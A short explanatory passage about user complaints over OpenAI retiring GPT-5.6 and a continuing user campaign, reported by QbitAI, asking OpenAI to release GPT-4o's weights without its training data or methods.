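As OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users again called the loss painful and the replacement inferior, according to Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). The campaign for GPT-4o was also still going. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a proposal that a supporter published that October, asking OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights but not its training data or methods. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. With the weights, campaigners could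 run the model themselves, but without ChatGPT's system prompt and whatever notes the service had saved about them, it might not give the replies they remembered.
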